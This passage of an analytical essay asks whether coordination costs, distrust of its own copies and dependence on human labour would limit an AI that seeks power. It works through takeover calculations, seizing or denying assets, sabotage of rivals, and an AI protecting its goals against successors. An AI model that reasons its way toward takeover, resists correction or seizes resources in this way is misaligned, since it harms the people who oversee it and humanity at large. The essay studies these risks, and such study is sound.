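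By this measure, an AI could own everything and still lack absolute power, because an owner whose orders aren't carried out correctly can't reliably bring about what it wants. Coordination costs therefore make a takeover worth less. Suppose an AI rates outcomes from 0 to 1, and expects 0.5 if it leaves things as they are and 0 if it tries to take over and fails. If success is worth 1, it should try when its chance of success is above 50%. If coordination problems reduce the value of success to 0.7, it needs a chance above 71%. But if it expects only 0.1 without a takeover, the required chance rises only from 10% to 14%. Coordination costs would therefore do more to restrain an AI that was already doing well than one that was doing badly.

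Tarsney thinks his result will be less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more is risky. Coordination costs could help keep the world that way if they stopped any one AI from outgrowing all the others.

### Power without profit

In Coase's account, a firm stops growing when the market or another firm can organise the next transaction as cheaply. Its managers may still be in full control at that size. An AI that wanted security or influence could grow past that point and accept a lower income. In the example, an AI that ran 14,000 assets instead of 10,000 would have 40% more assets and only 16% less income, and it could run nearly 20,000 before it started to lose money. Governments often make similar choices, such as keeping an unprofitable steelworks open in case of war.

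Control loss would not necessarily defeat an AI looking for influence, even though influence depends on others carrying out its orders. In Williamson's model, control loss limits profit, but not the total amount of work that gets done as the head wants. In the earlier example with a compliance parameter of 0.8, a firm with five levels does as much of what its head wants as about 4,100 perfectly obedient workers would. Adding a sixth level makes the firm lose money but raises the equivalent to about 33,000 workers. A ruler who could cover the loss from taxes might think the extra level worthwhile.

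The best reply is that waste reduces an owner's returns, so more efficient rivals will grow faster. If an oversized owner grows by 3% a year and a rival of the same size grows by 5%, the rival will be 2.6 times as large after fifty years. This pressure could limit an AI that has to compete on equal terms. It would do less to limit an AI that could tax its rivals or block them by force, or one that owned so much that it had few rivals left.

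### Corporations, governments and armies

Grace also tests the argument for AI risk by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals match human interests exactly. A company that cared only about revenue might profit for a while and then do serious damage. Corporations also achieve far more than any individual can. If the argument were sound as it stands, we should expect them to take control of the future, yet few people think they will. Perhaps they are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take control. Grace argues that anyone making the argument about AI would then have to explain why those restraints don't apply to AI as well.

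Defenders of the argument reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs only a small part of the population, its employees share its aims only partly, and coordinating them is expensive. AI systems, in contrast, could keep becoming more capable. This is a good reply, but it relies partly on coordination costs to explain why corporations are safe. If AI copies had similar costs, that difference would disappear. An owner could still make copies much faster than a company can recruit and train people, and the copies may be more skilled.

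*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to Grace's choice of example. The American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any corporation, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do.

The history of states is less reassuring than that of corporations. By the end of the Second World War, which killed over 60 million people, the Soviet Union had more than 11 million people in its armed forces. The armies in that war relied on telephones, radio and paper. Orders got lost, officers competed with one another, and supplies went to the wrong places, but the armies still grew large enough to do enormous harm. An AI that coordinated no better than a human state could presumably grow as large as one, so a limit of that sort gives little comfort.

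Coordination costs might still matter for the most extreme outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue some power from the claim that they would pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that an AI may want some power, as people do, but finds that the leading arguments don't establish the stronger claim. His objections mostly concern an AI's values. For example, he says that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

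Coordination costs could support Thorstad's conclusion for a different reason if they stopped an AI from growing before it could disempower everyone. No state has ruled the whole world, which is some evidence for such a limit. But resistance from other states would explain this fact at least as well, and a sufficiently capable AI might overcome that resistance.

### Running what it has seized

Norway's sovereign wealth fund leaves others to run the companies it invests in, but it relies on auditors to check their accounts, courts to enforce its rights, and stock exchanges where it can sell its shares. An AI might not have this support. Grace notes that AI systems may lack the legal rights people have, which would make it harder for them to trade or build up wealth. An AI that couldn't legally own shares would need people to hold them on its behalf, and those people might keep the shares for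 themselves.

An AI that took its holdings by force would have more trouble. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect coal that Germany owed them. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, with financial support from their government, and deliveries fell sharply. The occupiers controlled the mines but had to bring in their own people to run the railways. In the worked example, delegation pays only if an asset's managers take less than $100 a year in wages and theft combined. If workers refuse to cooperate, the asset may not even produce $100 a year.

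But the resistance in the Ruhr ended after about eight months, and coal deliveries resumed. A conqueror can also take over an organisation that already works. Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying their ruler, and on his orders they brought Pizarro a roomful of gold. An AI that gained control of a government might also leave the civil service, courts and markets in place and rely on them for most of the coordination.

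If an AI replaced hostile managers with its own copies, it would face the coordination costs again. Its need for willing managers is therefore a reason to buy assets instead of seizing them, but a weaker reason to want fewer assets. It could still gain a great deal of power by buying them peacefully.

### Keeping assets from others

An AI may care less about using an asset than about preventing someone else from using it, which usually takes much less information. The operators of an electricity grid must balance supply and demand from second to second, while a saboteur only needs to know which lines to cut. An army can close a port without knowing what the ships are carrying. If an AI wanted a factory only to keep it from a rival, it could lock the doors and would not need to coordinate production.

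According to Tarsney, one agent's power sometimes, but not always, comes at another's expense. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so every one of them has complete power over the order. But if agents want different things and refuse to yield, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An AI in this position might want its rivals to have less even if it had no use for what they lost. Tarsney leaves open how common such situations would be.

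An AI that denies assets to others has to keep watching them, because people repair what an attacker breaks, hide what they have left and look for allies. It would also lose whatever its rivals would have made for it or sold to it, perhaps including the chips and electricity it runs on. Gallow suggests that an AI might even have fewer choices in a future without people, since other agents tend to create new decisions to make. Denial therefore makes most sense for an AI that can already supply itself. Until an AI can do that, its dependence on other people's work probably restrains it more than the difficulty of coordinating its holdings does.

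### An AI that cannot trust its copies

The reply that an AI could copy itself assumes that it can rely on its copies, but the AI may have good reason not to. Copies of current AI systems can work against one another if they have different instructions, and they can pick up bad habits from what they read. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would fear more capable successors for the same reasons people fear advanced AI.

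Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal, because bending earned rewards during training. It trains a better successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient. The successor might come to value casting for its own sake. It would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a rival for metal.

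Exact copies avoid this problem because they need no new training. But Salib warns that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. Salib also warns that if the AI's goal refers to the AI itself, each copy will want to be the one that bends the metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

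Distrust could limit an AI's growth even if there were no coordination costs. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of turning against its owner, independently of the others, and one disloyal copy would destroy everything. If each of n copies adds one unit of value, the expected value after a year is n × 0.999ⁿ. This is 303 units with 500 copies, peaks at 368 with about 1,000, and falls to 34 with 5,000, so the owner should stop at about 1,000.

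This limit disappears if a disloyal copy can destroy only what it manages. The expected value of 5,000 copies is then 4,995 units, and more copies are always better. The limit also disappears if the copies either all stay loyal or all turn disloyal, since adding copies then doesn't make betrayal more likely. A cautious AI would therefore restrict what each copy could do and have others check its work. It would then have to pay for approvals and audits, which are incentive costs that loyal copies would have avoided. But these costs might stay the same per copy as the number of copies grows, in which case they would make growth less profitable without stopping it.

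Gans (2017) reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. An AI that wants paper clips may refrain from developing systems that are better at gaining power, because it might be unable to control them and they could take the resources it needs. Salib points out that the model makes two debatable assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by creating specialised systems for gaining power, and that it cannot ensure those systems have the right goals.

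The argument from distrust also assumes that an AI wants to protect its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss (2025) summarises a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without preserving them. Gallow, by contrast, finds that in many simple choices an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than change them. The disagreement matters most for an AI considering changing itself. An AI that keeps its own goals but creates a separate rival has reason to worry, because the rival may take things the first AI still wants.

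Even a distrustful AI might keep acquiring assets. It could avoid making copies and still buy land, shares or faster hardware for itself. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly safe form of self-improvement, though it could change the AI's priorities, and people might notice if the AI had to build a chip factory. Fear of rivals could also make the AI want more resources to defend itself.

Competition would make restraint harder to keep up, because an AI that refused to copy or improve itself could fall behind others that were willing to. Salib thinks AIs could agree to hold back together, since research in game theory suggests that they may find cooperation easier than people do. But if AIs could make reliable agreements with unrelated AIs, they could probably make them with their own copies too, and would then have less reason to avoid copying themselves.

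Salib expects the restraint to last only until an AI learns how to give its successors the goals it wants. Recognising the danger should be easier than building a better AI, and building one should be easier than controlling its goals. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human ability if the decision were left to AIs. Progress has not paused so far, but people still decide when to train new models, so this hardly tests the prediction. An AI that held back for this reason would have a strong incentive to find a way to check its copies' goals, and could then start making more copies.
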